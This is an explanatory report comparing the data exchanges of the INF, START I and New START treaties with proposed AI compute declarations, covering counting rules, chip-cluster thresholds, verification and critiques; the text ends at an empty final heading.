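# Arms-control data exchanges in START and INF as models for AI compute declarations

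## The treaties and the proposals that borrow from them

An arms-control data exchange is a treaty obligation to give another state an agreed list of one's weapons and their locations, and to keep that list current. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the most elaborate versions in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF) of 1987 and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991. Russia took over the Soviet Union's role, and a successor treaty, New START, continued the exchanges from 2011.

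Researchers who study international AI agreements have looked to these treaties for ways to track computing hardware. Several propose compute declarations, in which a state would formally tell other states or an international body where its large AI chip clusters are and what they contain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical options, describes such ideas as still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The missile treaties, by contrast, provide decades of practice to study.

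### What the treaties limited and how they ended

INF banned all land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional, but not missiles on ships or aircraft. START I and New START capped the number of strategic weapons each side could have, meaning the long-range missiles and bombers with which the two countries can strike each other's territory. Any object that a treaty bans, caps or counts is a treaty-limited item.

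| Treaty | Signed | In force | Main limits | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | December 1987 | June 1988 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Lapsed 2 August 2019 |
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | Per side: 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers | Expired 5 December 2009 |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | Per side: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers deployed or in reserve | Expired 5 February 2026 |

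INF ended after a dispute over compliance. The Congressional Research Service's 2019 report *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces the dispute to a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The State Department announced in 2014 that Russia had violated the treaty, which Russia consistently denied. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019. START I instead expired at the end of its fifteen-year term, and New START took effect fourteen months later.

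New START had a ten-year term and one possible extension of five years, which Presidents Biden and Putin used in 2021. Its data exchange ended before the treaty expired, when Russia stopped sending data and notifications in 2023 and the United States responded in kind. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the central limits for a further year. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the offer included no verification. Washington had not replied when the treaty expired, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. Without declared data, the other side can check very little of such a promise.

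Nothing has replaced the exchange since. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps toward limits on arsenals. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it gave no timetable for the dialogue. Proposals to use START as a model for AI therefore borrow a method that the countries that invented it have stopped using with each other.

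### The shared design

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union verified agreements from a distance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) recounts that Soviet objections to on-site inspection had blocked earlier deals. The agreements of the early 1970s therefore relied on "national technical means", which are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts. These systems work from outside the other country's territory, and states would run them even without a treaty, but a treaty adds protection for them. START I and New START both forbade each party to interfere with the other's national technical means, or to use concealment that would impede verification by them, with exceptions such as ordinary shelters for weapons.

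The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes how US analysts tried to estimate Soviet missile production by watching factories with satellites. They could not watch all the time, and on busy days they could not easily tell which vehicles carried treaty-limited missiles. From INF onward, the parties cooperated to fill such gaps, and all three treaties combined the same four elements.

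The data exchanges started with a list in which each side declared the numbers, types and locations of its treaty-limited items. Every facility on the list became a declared site. INF and START I put this database in a Memorandum of Understanding attached to the treaty. The parties then replaced the figures at regular intervals, twice a year under New START, to keep the list current. Between updates they sent notifications, which were messages in a fixed format that each reported one planned or completed change, such as the movement of a missile from one base to another. Finally, inspectors visited declared sites and compared what they found with the list.

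In New START's first eleven months, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. The United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States. START I had provided for twelve kinds of inspection. The Congressional Research Service stresses that inspectors under START were meant to confirm what their governments already knew from satellites, exchanged data and notifications, rather than to provide an independent source of information.

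The list made even a small number of visits worthwhile. Suppose inspectors arrive at a base and find nine missiles. Without a declaration, they learn only how many missiles are at that base, and the national total is as uncertain as before. If the other side has declared eight missiles there, the ninth is evidence of a violation, whatever the national total. A government that wants to keep extra missiles must then keep them away from every place an inspector might visit, which requires separate storage and maintenance and increases the risk that somebody notices.

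The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no such list. In it, the United States and Russia agreed to hold no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012, but the treaty had no definitions or verification provisions. Each government decided for itself which warheads to count and declared the total. Neither could confirm the other's figure, even with the inspections that START I still provided, because they had never agreed which warheads counted.

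The two governments also needed a channel for notifications. In September 1987, three months before they signed INF, they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in Washington under the State Department and one in Moscow under the defense ministry. Staff there exchanged treaty messages around the clock over a dedicated link, but left judgments about compliance to others. Each government could therefore report a missile's movement directly to the other without waiting for a meeting of ambassadors.

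Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate INF, told the Senate in 1988 that the treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" against a militarily meaningful deployment. In the 1970s, American officials had asked whether they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. The Reagan administration wanted to detect lesser violations too, but the Congressional Research Service observes that the two standards were similar in practice. A compute declaration would need a similar standard, and its drafters would first have to say how many hidden chips are significant.

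### AI hardware, and why the proposals count it

AI chips are processors that perform vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers use them to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using a large body of data, and then to run it. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually measure their combined computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one task, and a data center is the building that houses one or more clusters with their power supply and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt facility with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

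They also cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. New START allowed its two parties a combined 1,600 launchers, so there are more than 12,000 chips for every launcher allowed. Companies own most of the chips, and an owner can swap one chip for another of the same model without anyone noticing, which would be much harder to do with intercontinental missiles.

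Models would be even harder to declare. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has it can copy it to another country without moving anything a satellite could see. Inspectors would also find it hard to judge what a declared model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method detects the harm an AI system might do before it happens.

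Chips at least have a location and a manufacturer. Koopmanschap and Barten note how few manufacturers there are. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. New chips therefore pass through a handful of places where somebody could record them.

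A chip count is only a proxy for what governments would care about, which is the AI systems the chips can produce. START I also used a proxy. Its negotiators attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile and calculated the total from the number of missiles. This worked because the attributed numbers stayed fairly stable over the years and inspectors could check that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it. No similarly stable figure links a chip to the AI it can produce.

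### The draft agreement of 2025

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full treaty text with commentary. It contains 26 of the 34 kinds of measure that Koopmanschap and Barten list in their comparison of eight proposals, more than any other proposal.

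Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body under the council would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join but few to vote on changes, so that the rules can adapt quickly. The two leading states could also verify compliance through their own efforts, which makes the scheme more like START than its global membership suggests.

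The main limits apply to training, measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that a training run uses. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The drafters estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ceiling. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, an amount of hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025. To enforce these limits, the coalition would need a register of chips and sites, including chips already in use. The drafters think voluntary submission would not be enough because each of the two powers would assume that the other was hiding chips.

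The missile treaties used lists differently. Under INF, any banned missile was a violation wherever it stood, and under START I, so was any missile above the cap. The MIRI draft leaves most chips lawful and mainly restricts how their owners use them. An accurate register would lead monitors to the right buildings, but they would still have to find out what the machines inside were computing.

The draft also restricts AI research, which no missile treaty did, because chip counts are a weak proxy for AI ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a result that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years, with a training run of the same length. A declaration with a fixed size threshold would therefore miss more and more of the training it was meant to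 cover.

The drafters concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and describe a staged version that begins with confidence-building and transparency. A data exchange would fit that first stage, and it has support well beyond MIRI. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations. The eighth is *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. Koopmanschap and Barten do not credit it with a location registry, although the paper lists chip registries among its tools.

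### Baker's comparison and the work since

Writers on AI governance had invoked nuclear arms control for years, but Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no earlier study that looked closely at how its verification worked. The paper covers nonproliferation treaties, US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear testing. For each, Baker reviews the methods, the negotiating politics and the record of catching cheats, then asks whether verifying rules on large-scale AI training would face worse obstacles than nuclear verification did.

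The strongest verification system in each family had no known major failure and detected the few known serious violations. For the missile treaties, these systems were INF, START I and New START. Weaker predecessors failed. In Iraq, inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear facilities while the government pursued a weapon at undeclared ones.

The record includes only known violations, so it could be missing some that nobody detected. The INF case is also weaker evidence for data exchanges than it seems. US intelligence dates the start of the 9M729 program to the mid-2000s, after the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so national intelligence detected the violation, not the list or the inspectors.

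Baker's optimism about AI depends on two preparations that would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level states managed with nuclear weapons. The first is to develop affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing their owners' secrets. The second is to set up an early, incomplete verification system that governments can tighten when they want to. The missile treaties offer a precedent for the second, because Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of strategic missiles, which mattered more. Baker also grants that states are currently less willing to accept costly verification for AI than they were for nuclear weapons.

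Later studies mostly confirm how demanding the first preparation is. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) conclude that many agreements could likely be verified, even at short notice, given substantial political will. But they find that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research first. The 2026 survey of hardware governance reaches a similar conclusion about chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proofs of what a training run did. Much of the appeal of lists, notifications and inspections is that they depend far less on such inventions. Belfield suggests starting with trial inspections of only the largest clusters, where inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone has tampered with remote monitors.

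Other work separates two parts of verification, checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does both for states' declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which mentions START as a possible model for AI agreements, offers a tool for checking correctness only. A verifier would record a fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a declared data center, and the operator would later have to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. The method does not cover undeclared data centers.

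Koopmanschap and Barten regard completeness as the weaker point. They find that existing proposals focus mostly on controlling known facilities and less on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls, because a smaller cluster fits into a more ordinary building, and there are many more of those to search.

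## Deciding what has to be declared

States have to agree on what belongs on a list before they can look for sites missing from it. INF and START I contain pages of rules for counting missiles, because crews store missiles in pieces and move them in closed containers, and outsiders can't see how many warheads a missile carries. A compute declaration would need similar rules for hardware that companies buy, rent out and replace every few years.

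### How the treaties counted missiles

The *INF Treaty* (1987) listed existing missile types that it covered automatically. The American types were the Pershing II, the Pershing IA and the BGM-109G cruise missile. The five Soviet types included the RSD-10, which the United States called the SS-20. Whether the treaty covered any other missile depended on its range, defined as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it if it was a ballistic missile, or how far it could fly before its fuel ran out if it was a cruise missile.

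The negotiators also had to decide what counted as one missile. Crews may store a ballistic missile's stages (the rocket sections that burn one after another) separately, so INF counted the longest stage as a complete missile. Other missiles travel inside the canister that launches them, so a canister of the type used for an intermediate-range missile counted as a missile unless its owner proved, to the other side's satisfaction, that there was none inside. For a cruise missile, INF counted the airframe. Inspectors could see each of these objects without opening anything.

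START I (US Department of State, *START Treaty*) took the same approach to intercontinental missiles. A first stage counted as a whole missile. A canister counted as full from when it left the plant where it was loaded until the missile was launched or removed for elimination. A deployed launcher counted as holding a missile even if the missile had been removed and not replaced. New missiles counted once they left the factory. A new silo counted once its concrete was poured or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first.

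Warheads were harder to count because inspectors could not see them from outside the missile. The Memorandum of Understanding gave a fixed number for each existing missile type. For a new type, the number was the most reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) that its owner had flight-tested on it. If a missile went through the release procedure without releasing anything, that also added one to the total.

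A party might still have tested a large missile with few warheads and loaded more later. START I therefore set a minimum warhead count for most new types. The minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, its payload) divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 150 kilograms would have counted as carrying at least five warheads.

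The rules for counting bomber warheads were openly artificial. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight. A bomber with only other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. The treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads therefore applied to a calculated total rather than the number of physical warheads. This worked because both sides could calculate the same total from things they could see, and a unit for AI chips could be just as artificial.

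### Missiles and chips compared

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were in operation, assuming installation takes three months. These figures come mostly from company revenue, prices and press reports. Most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. An outside estimate that uncertain could not show that a country's declaration was a few thousand chips short.

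Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their asset records would supply much of an American declaration. But the owner is often not the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing capacity on long-term contracts. Customers can also rent chips in another country and use them remotely.

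| | Missiles | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | At most 1,600 launchers for both sides together under New START | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 |
| Owners | Two governments | Mostly companies; five hold 71 percent of capacity |
| Makers | A few defense plants in each country | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of them; very few factories produce them |
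| Uses | Delivering weapons | Training and running AI, scientific computing, other commercial work |
| Size | A Minuteman III is about 18 meters long | Fits in a hand |
| Service life | Decades | Typically three to six years |
| Resale | No open market | Ordinary secondhand trade, and smuggling |
| Rental | None | By the hour or for years, also across borders |

The largest concentrations of compute are easy to identify. In November 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, had 1,019,000, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had 818,000. A state could declare a site like these in one line, even though the chips inside outnumber all the missiles START I ever covered by several hundred to one.

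The same chip can also be used for different kinds of work. Serial numbers can help show whether an operator has swapped one H100 for another, but not whether the same H100 has switched from weather forecasting to training a language model. Epoch AI notes that many clusters do non-AI work on chips that could run AI, though some of these clusters lack the networking that the most demanding AI work requires.

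The missile negotiators banned interchangeable parts. INF allowed each side to produce one type of missile stage that looked like a banned one, provided the two were not interchangeable. START I required canisters for different types of missile to look different, and bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles to be distinguishable from bombers of the same type without them. Chip companies have no commercial reason to make a version of the H100 for science that looks different from the version for AI.

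Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft treaty therefore counts any chips that could be configured for training or running AI, whatever the owner intends. START I contained the same kind of presumption. Once a party had flight-tested one missile of a type for weapon delivery, every missile of that type counted as a weapon. The draft also treats a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the coalition's technical body certifies its destruction, much as START I did with canisters. Otherwise an owner could write off a thousand chips as defective and install them somewhere else.

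### H100-equivalents and the line at 16

The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the draft offers a second measure that multiplies the speed by the number's length in bits. At 16 bits, an H100 scores 989 times 16, or 15,824. At 8 bits it does about 1,978 trillion operations per second, and 1,978 times 8 is also 15,824. An owner therefore could not lower the score by quoting the speed in a different format.

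Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster", which its government must place in a declared and monitored facility. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Few homes or offices have an internet connection that fast, while machines inside a data center usually have much faster links. Three servers with eight H100s each would be covered if they were in the same building, even if they were not connected. Two such servers would not be covered, because they total exactly 16.

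The number 16 comes from the draft's limits on training, which require approval above 10^22 operations and prohibit runs above 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that spend half their capacity on useful work:

- Sixteen H100s at half utilization perform 16 × 1.978 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.
- At that speed, 10^22 operations take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
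- A run of 10^24 operations is a hundred times longer and takes about two years.

The owner of an undeclared cluster could thus exceed the approval threshold in about a week. Reaching the prohibited level would take so long that the drafters call it "somewhat impractical", but they think a lower cutoff, such as eight, might become necessary.

A cluster just below the threshold could still take part in a larger training run, because distributed training splits one run among machines in different places that exchange results over ordinary networks. The draft already prohibited this, since chips that work together count as one cluster, but an inspector who found a single small set of machines might be unable to show that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a change to the definition, under which a cluster also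 counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s.

The memory test matters most for older chips. Nvidia's A100 has just under a third of the H100's speed, but its larger version has the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Under the speed test alone, someone could keep about 50 of these A100s together, enough to hold a much larger model than 16 could. MIRI's simulations suggest that adding the memory test nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many separate sets of machines.

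### Choosing a threshold

A line at 16 suits a treaty that prohibits training above 10^24 operations. An agreement meant only for transparency could set the line much higher and list far fewer sites. The table compares four possible lines, using the same speed assumptions as the calculation above. Its last column leaves out losses when distant sites have to work together.

| Declare clusters above | Sites on the list | Time for a cluster at the line to reach 10^24 operations | Undeclared clusters needed to hold 100,000 H100-equivalents |
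|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Probably many thousands | 2 years | 6,250 |
| 1,000 | Unknown, likely more than a thousand | 12 days | 100 |
| 10,000 | About 40 known in mid-June 2026, probably several hundred in all | 28 hours | 10 |
| 100,000 | About 25 known in mid-June 2026 | 3 hours | 1 |

The counts for the two highest lines come from Epoch AI's site-by-site estimates. They are minimums, especially at 10,000. By September 2026 the group was tracking 86 sites, which held about 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to its *AI data centers*. If the other 56 percent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents sat in sites averaging 30,000 each, there would be about 370 more sites. The counts for the two lower lines are guesses.

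Lowering the threshold changes what kinds of owners have to report, as well as how many. At 100,000 H100-equivalents, the known owners are nearly all large technology and cloud companies. A threshold of 10,000 could include the European Union's planned network of 19 AI Factories, public facilities for researchers and small firms. *Built for Purpose* (Sieker, 2025) gives their size as up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each. At 16, universities would have to report too. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 752 older chips in Berzelius, a research machine in Linköping, Sweden. If all are A100s, they come to roughly 240 H100-equivalents, well below 1,000 but fifteen times the draft's threshold of 16.

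A high threshold would also make the exchange lopsided. Of the roughly 25 known sites above 100,000, one is in China (Alibaba's at Zhangbei), one is in Malaysia, and the rest are in the United States. China may well have more, since Epoch AI is still expanding its coverage abroad. But based on current public knowledge, the United States would hand over some two dozen entries and receive one. Under INF and START, both sides had long lists, so each received substantial information in return for its own.

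Splitting a cluster to avoid declaring it is easiest when the declaration threshold is high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a training run that splits 100,000 H100s evenly across 20 data centers. A threshold of 10,000 H100s per site would miss all 20 data centers, while a threshold of 1,000 would catch all of them. To stay below a threshold of 16, the operator would need more than 6,250 separate sites, each with its own power, network connection and maintenance.

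Operators might also split a cluster on paper. If a treaty counted each building separately, a company could divide a campus of 150,000 H100-equivalents into two entries of 75,000 and report neither. The draft's networking test would count the two buildings together if the link between them was fast enough. A distance rule like Epoch AI's would do so without anyone having to inspect the cables. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, whether or not a network connects them.

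Scher and colleagues also consider lowering the threshold in stages, starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and moving to those above 10,000 in the next thirty. Governments would begin with the sites that are hardest to hide, since intelligence agencies can probably find data centers down to about 10,000. But owners of smaller clusters would know how long they had to move them or break them up.

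### Keeping the unit usable as chips improve

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that H100s brought in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it. The H100 equivalent remains usable as the H100 is replaced because the unit is defined as a fixed speed. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 units, and seven of them exceed the draft's threshold. START I needed special rules and sometimes further negotiation when a new missile appeared, but a new chip can be counted by dividing its speed by the H100's.

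The result still depends on a figure that the chip's designer publishes. Epoch AI calls its version of the unit an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specification. The ratio between two chips can also change with the number format, so a treaty would have to specify which format to use. START I offers a useful precedent. It set a minimum warhead count based on weight, which guarded against owners who tested missiles with too few warheads. A chip treaty could let inspectors run a standard test on a sample of each new model and use the higher of the measured and published speeds.

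Declared chips would be replaced constantly. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years, so a treaty with New START's ten-year term would outlast nearly every chip on its first list. The size of the largest data center has also doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The first site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and less than two years later about 25 had. A fixed declaration threshold would therefore cover more sites each year.

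Better training methods, however, let the same hardware train more capable models over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model falls by anywhere from threefold a year, the drafters' figure, to as much as sixtyfold. If a model takes two years to train on 16 H100s today, then at the low estimate the same hardware could train an equally capable one in about eight months a year from now, and in under three months the year after. At the high estimate, it would take twelve days after one year. Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, warns that computing limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

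Unlike START I's warhead numbers, a compute threshold therefore needs someone with the power to change it. Under the 2025 draft, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto a permanent change.

### Can anyone count a general-purpose technology?

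Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they call it a category error to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" logic to AI. They regard AI as a general-purpose capability and the competition over it as a contest between industries. They note that the same model can do legal work, help a fraudster and assist a biologist within a single day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They argue that chip-hours, model weights, engineers and electricity are what matter, and that none of these is suitable for inspections or ceilings.

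History gives them some support. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They point out that treaties of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries restricted particular weapons, such as poison gas and submarines, or how armies used them. None tried to stop the spread of chemistry or engines. INF and START followed that pattern, since an intermediate-range missile has no large civilian market that a ban would disrupt.

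The usual reply is to distinguish AI from the hardware it needs. Lamberth and Scharre themselves list limits on computing hardware as one way states might verify an agreement on military AI. Few factories make the chips, and Barnett notes that relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. Chip-hours are also easier to limit than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, because they are chips multiplied by time. A site with 10,000 chips cannot supply more than 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, however its customers use them.

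Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on much the same knowledge. They want the United States and its allies to deny China cloud access, manufacturing tools and chips, including those already in circulation. Officials could hardly enforce that without records of who has the chips and where they are. Dodge and Hochberg disagree with the treaty drafters mostly about China, which they expect would sign an agreement and then cheat. That is a serious objection to relying on declarations, but it would apply equally to a missile treaty.

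Dodge and Hochberg's evidence on enforcement is harder to answer. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading sellers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Dodge and Hochberg also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. A list of hardware by location would show which country rented chips were in, but not who was using them. Small gaps in the declarations would also matter. If they covered 99 percent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1 percent would be 200,000, as many as the largest data center in the world had in February 2025.

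Counting chips also works better for training than for use. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A declaration could therefore help states notice where a new model might be in training, but it would do little to control one that already exists. Declarations may not stay useful even for training. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the bottlenecks in chip supply will last five to ten years, and Barnett expects that chips already sold will be much harder to track than new ones.

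## Drawing up the first list

A first list has to describe a single day, because missiles and chips keep moving while officials count them. The INF list recorded holdings as of 1 November 1987, five weeks before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. The START I list recorded holdings as of 1 September 1990, eleven months before that treaty was signed. In both cases, each government could study the other's figures before committing itself.

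### Inside the INF memorandum

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987) first defines twelve terms, mostly kinds of facility, such as a launcher repair facility or a test range. It then gives national totals for intermediate-range missiles, which had ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 kilometers, and shorter-range missiles, which had ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometers. Deployed missiles were those at operating bases, while non-deployed missiles were at places such as storage depots and factories.

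| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles, deployed | 429 | 470 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, non-deployed | 260 | 356 |
| **Intermediate-range missiles, total** | **689** | **826** |
| Launchers for them | 282 | 608 |
| Shorter-range missiles, deployed | 0 | 387 |
| Shorter-range missiles, non-deployed | 178 | 539 |
| **Shorter-range missiles, total** | **178** | **926** |
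| Launchers for them | 1 | 237 |

The Soviet Union therefore declared 1,752 missiles and the United States 867. The rest of the memorandum breaks these totals down by place. This is the entry for Postavy, a base in what is now Belarus:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Missile type | SS-20 |
| Deployment area | Four corner points, the first at 55°12′13″ N, 27°00′00″ E |
| Missile operating base | 55°09′47″ N, 26°54′21″ E |
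| Missiles | 9 |
| Launchers | 9 |
| Launch canisters | 9 |
| Missile transporter vehicles | 0 |
| Fixed structures for launchers | 9 |
| Training missiles | 0 |

One second of latitude is about 31 meters, so the coordinates are precise enough to locate a particular part of the base. A site diagram of each base showed its boundaries. Entries for American bases also listed spare missiles separately. The entry for Schwäbisch Gmünd in West Germany listed 40 Pershing II missiles, including four spares, and 36 launchers.

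The memorandum also lists empty sites, such as Woensdrecht in the Netherlands, which appears with no missiles or launchers. Its fourth section, *Shorter-Range Missiles, Launchers of Such Missiles and Support Equipment*, lists the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk with zeros in every column. A separate line for items in transit lists one American missile. The pages that follow record 84 Soviet cruise missiles of a type that never entered service, stored at Jelgava in Latvia, and give the dimensions and weight of every type. An SS-20 was 16.49 meters long and weighed 42.7 metric tons in its canister.

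The list also restricted where each side could keep its missiles. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which explained the treaty to the Senate article by article, notes that intermediate-range missiles awaiting destruction had to stay in the listed areas and facilities unless they were in transit. Neither side could add a base or move a boundary. A missile found anywhere else was a violation, even if its owner had counted it correctly in the national total.

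### START I's ten annexes

START I covered larger forces and much of the infrastructure behind them, including facilities that inspectors had no right to visit. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* describes four sections of totals and ten annexes. Annexes A to C list land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers by base, and Annex D covers space launch sites. Annex E, for eliminated facilities, was empty at signature. Annexes F to H contain technical data, and Annex I covers other items, ranging from museum pieces to the flight routes of inspectors' aircraft. Annex J contains the rules for filling in the rest of the memorandum.

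The negotiators used different signs for different kinds of missing data. "NONE" meant that a party had no such item or facility. A dash meant that the category did not apply to that party, and a blank meant that the party would supply the data once they existed. These signs would suit data centers, since many sites have halls under construction. An operator could leave the chip count for an unfinished hall blank, which would commit its government to report the number later, whereas a zero would suggest that the operator planned to install nothing.

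Because the Soviet list recorded forces as of 1 September 1990, it included 12 missile launchers on a submarine that the Soviet Navy had eliminated before the treaty was signed. They would come off the list only in the first update. The Soviet Union also declared 37 fixed test launchers, although the treaty allowed 25. This was not a violation, because the limit applied only from entry into force, but both governments could see that Moscow had to destroy 12 of them by then.

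Some entries listed weapons somewhere other than their actual location. Both sides listed submarines undergoing an overhaul at their home bases, which kept naval shipyards and their sensitive equipment out of the treaty. The United States listed the submarines operating from Holy Loch in Scotland under a facility in Charleston, South Carolina. A compute declaration would need similar conventions for servers away for repair and for data centers that a company from one country runs in another. INF made the missiles' owner responsible for declaring them, so the American list included bases in five allied countries. Under MIRI's 2025 draft, each state instead declares the clusters within its own jurisdiction, whoever owns them.

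The United States Department of State's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* sets the rules for site diagrams. Each side had 30 days after signature to hand over diagrams of the sites open to inspection, which START I barred the receiving side from publishing. Each diagram had to be to scale, with an arrow to true north, and the site had to fill about 80 percent of the page in one direction. The diagram also had to show road and rail entrances, and every structure that was meant for declared items and big enough to hold them, unless its door was too small for the items to pass through.

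Power supply and cooling would be a better test than size for chips, because almost any building could hold a few racks of servers. An H100 needs roughly a kilowatt, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a diagram could show every room able to power and cool a megawatt of computers, enough for about 1,000 chips. At the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, the same rule would cover any room with about 16 kilowatts, including many ordinary server rooms.

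### Declared but not agreed

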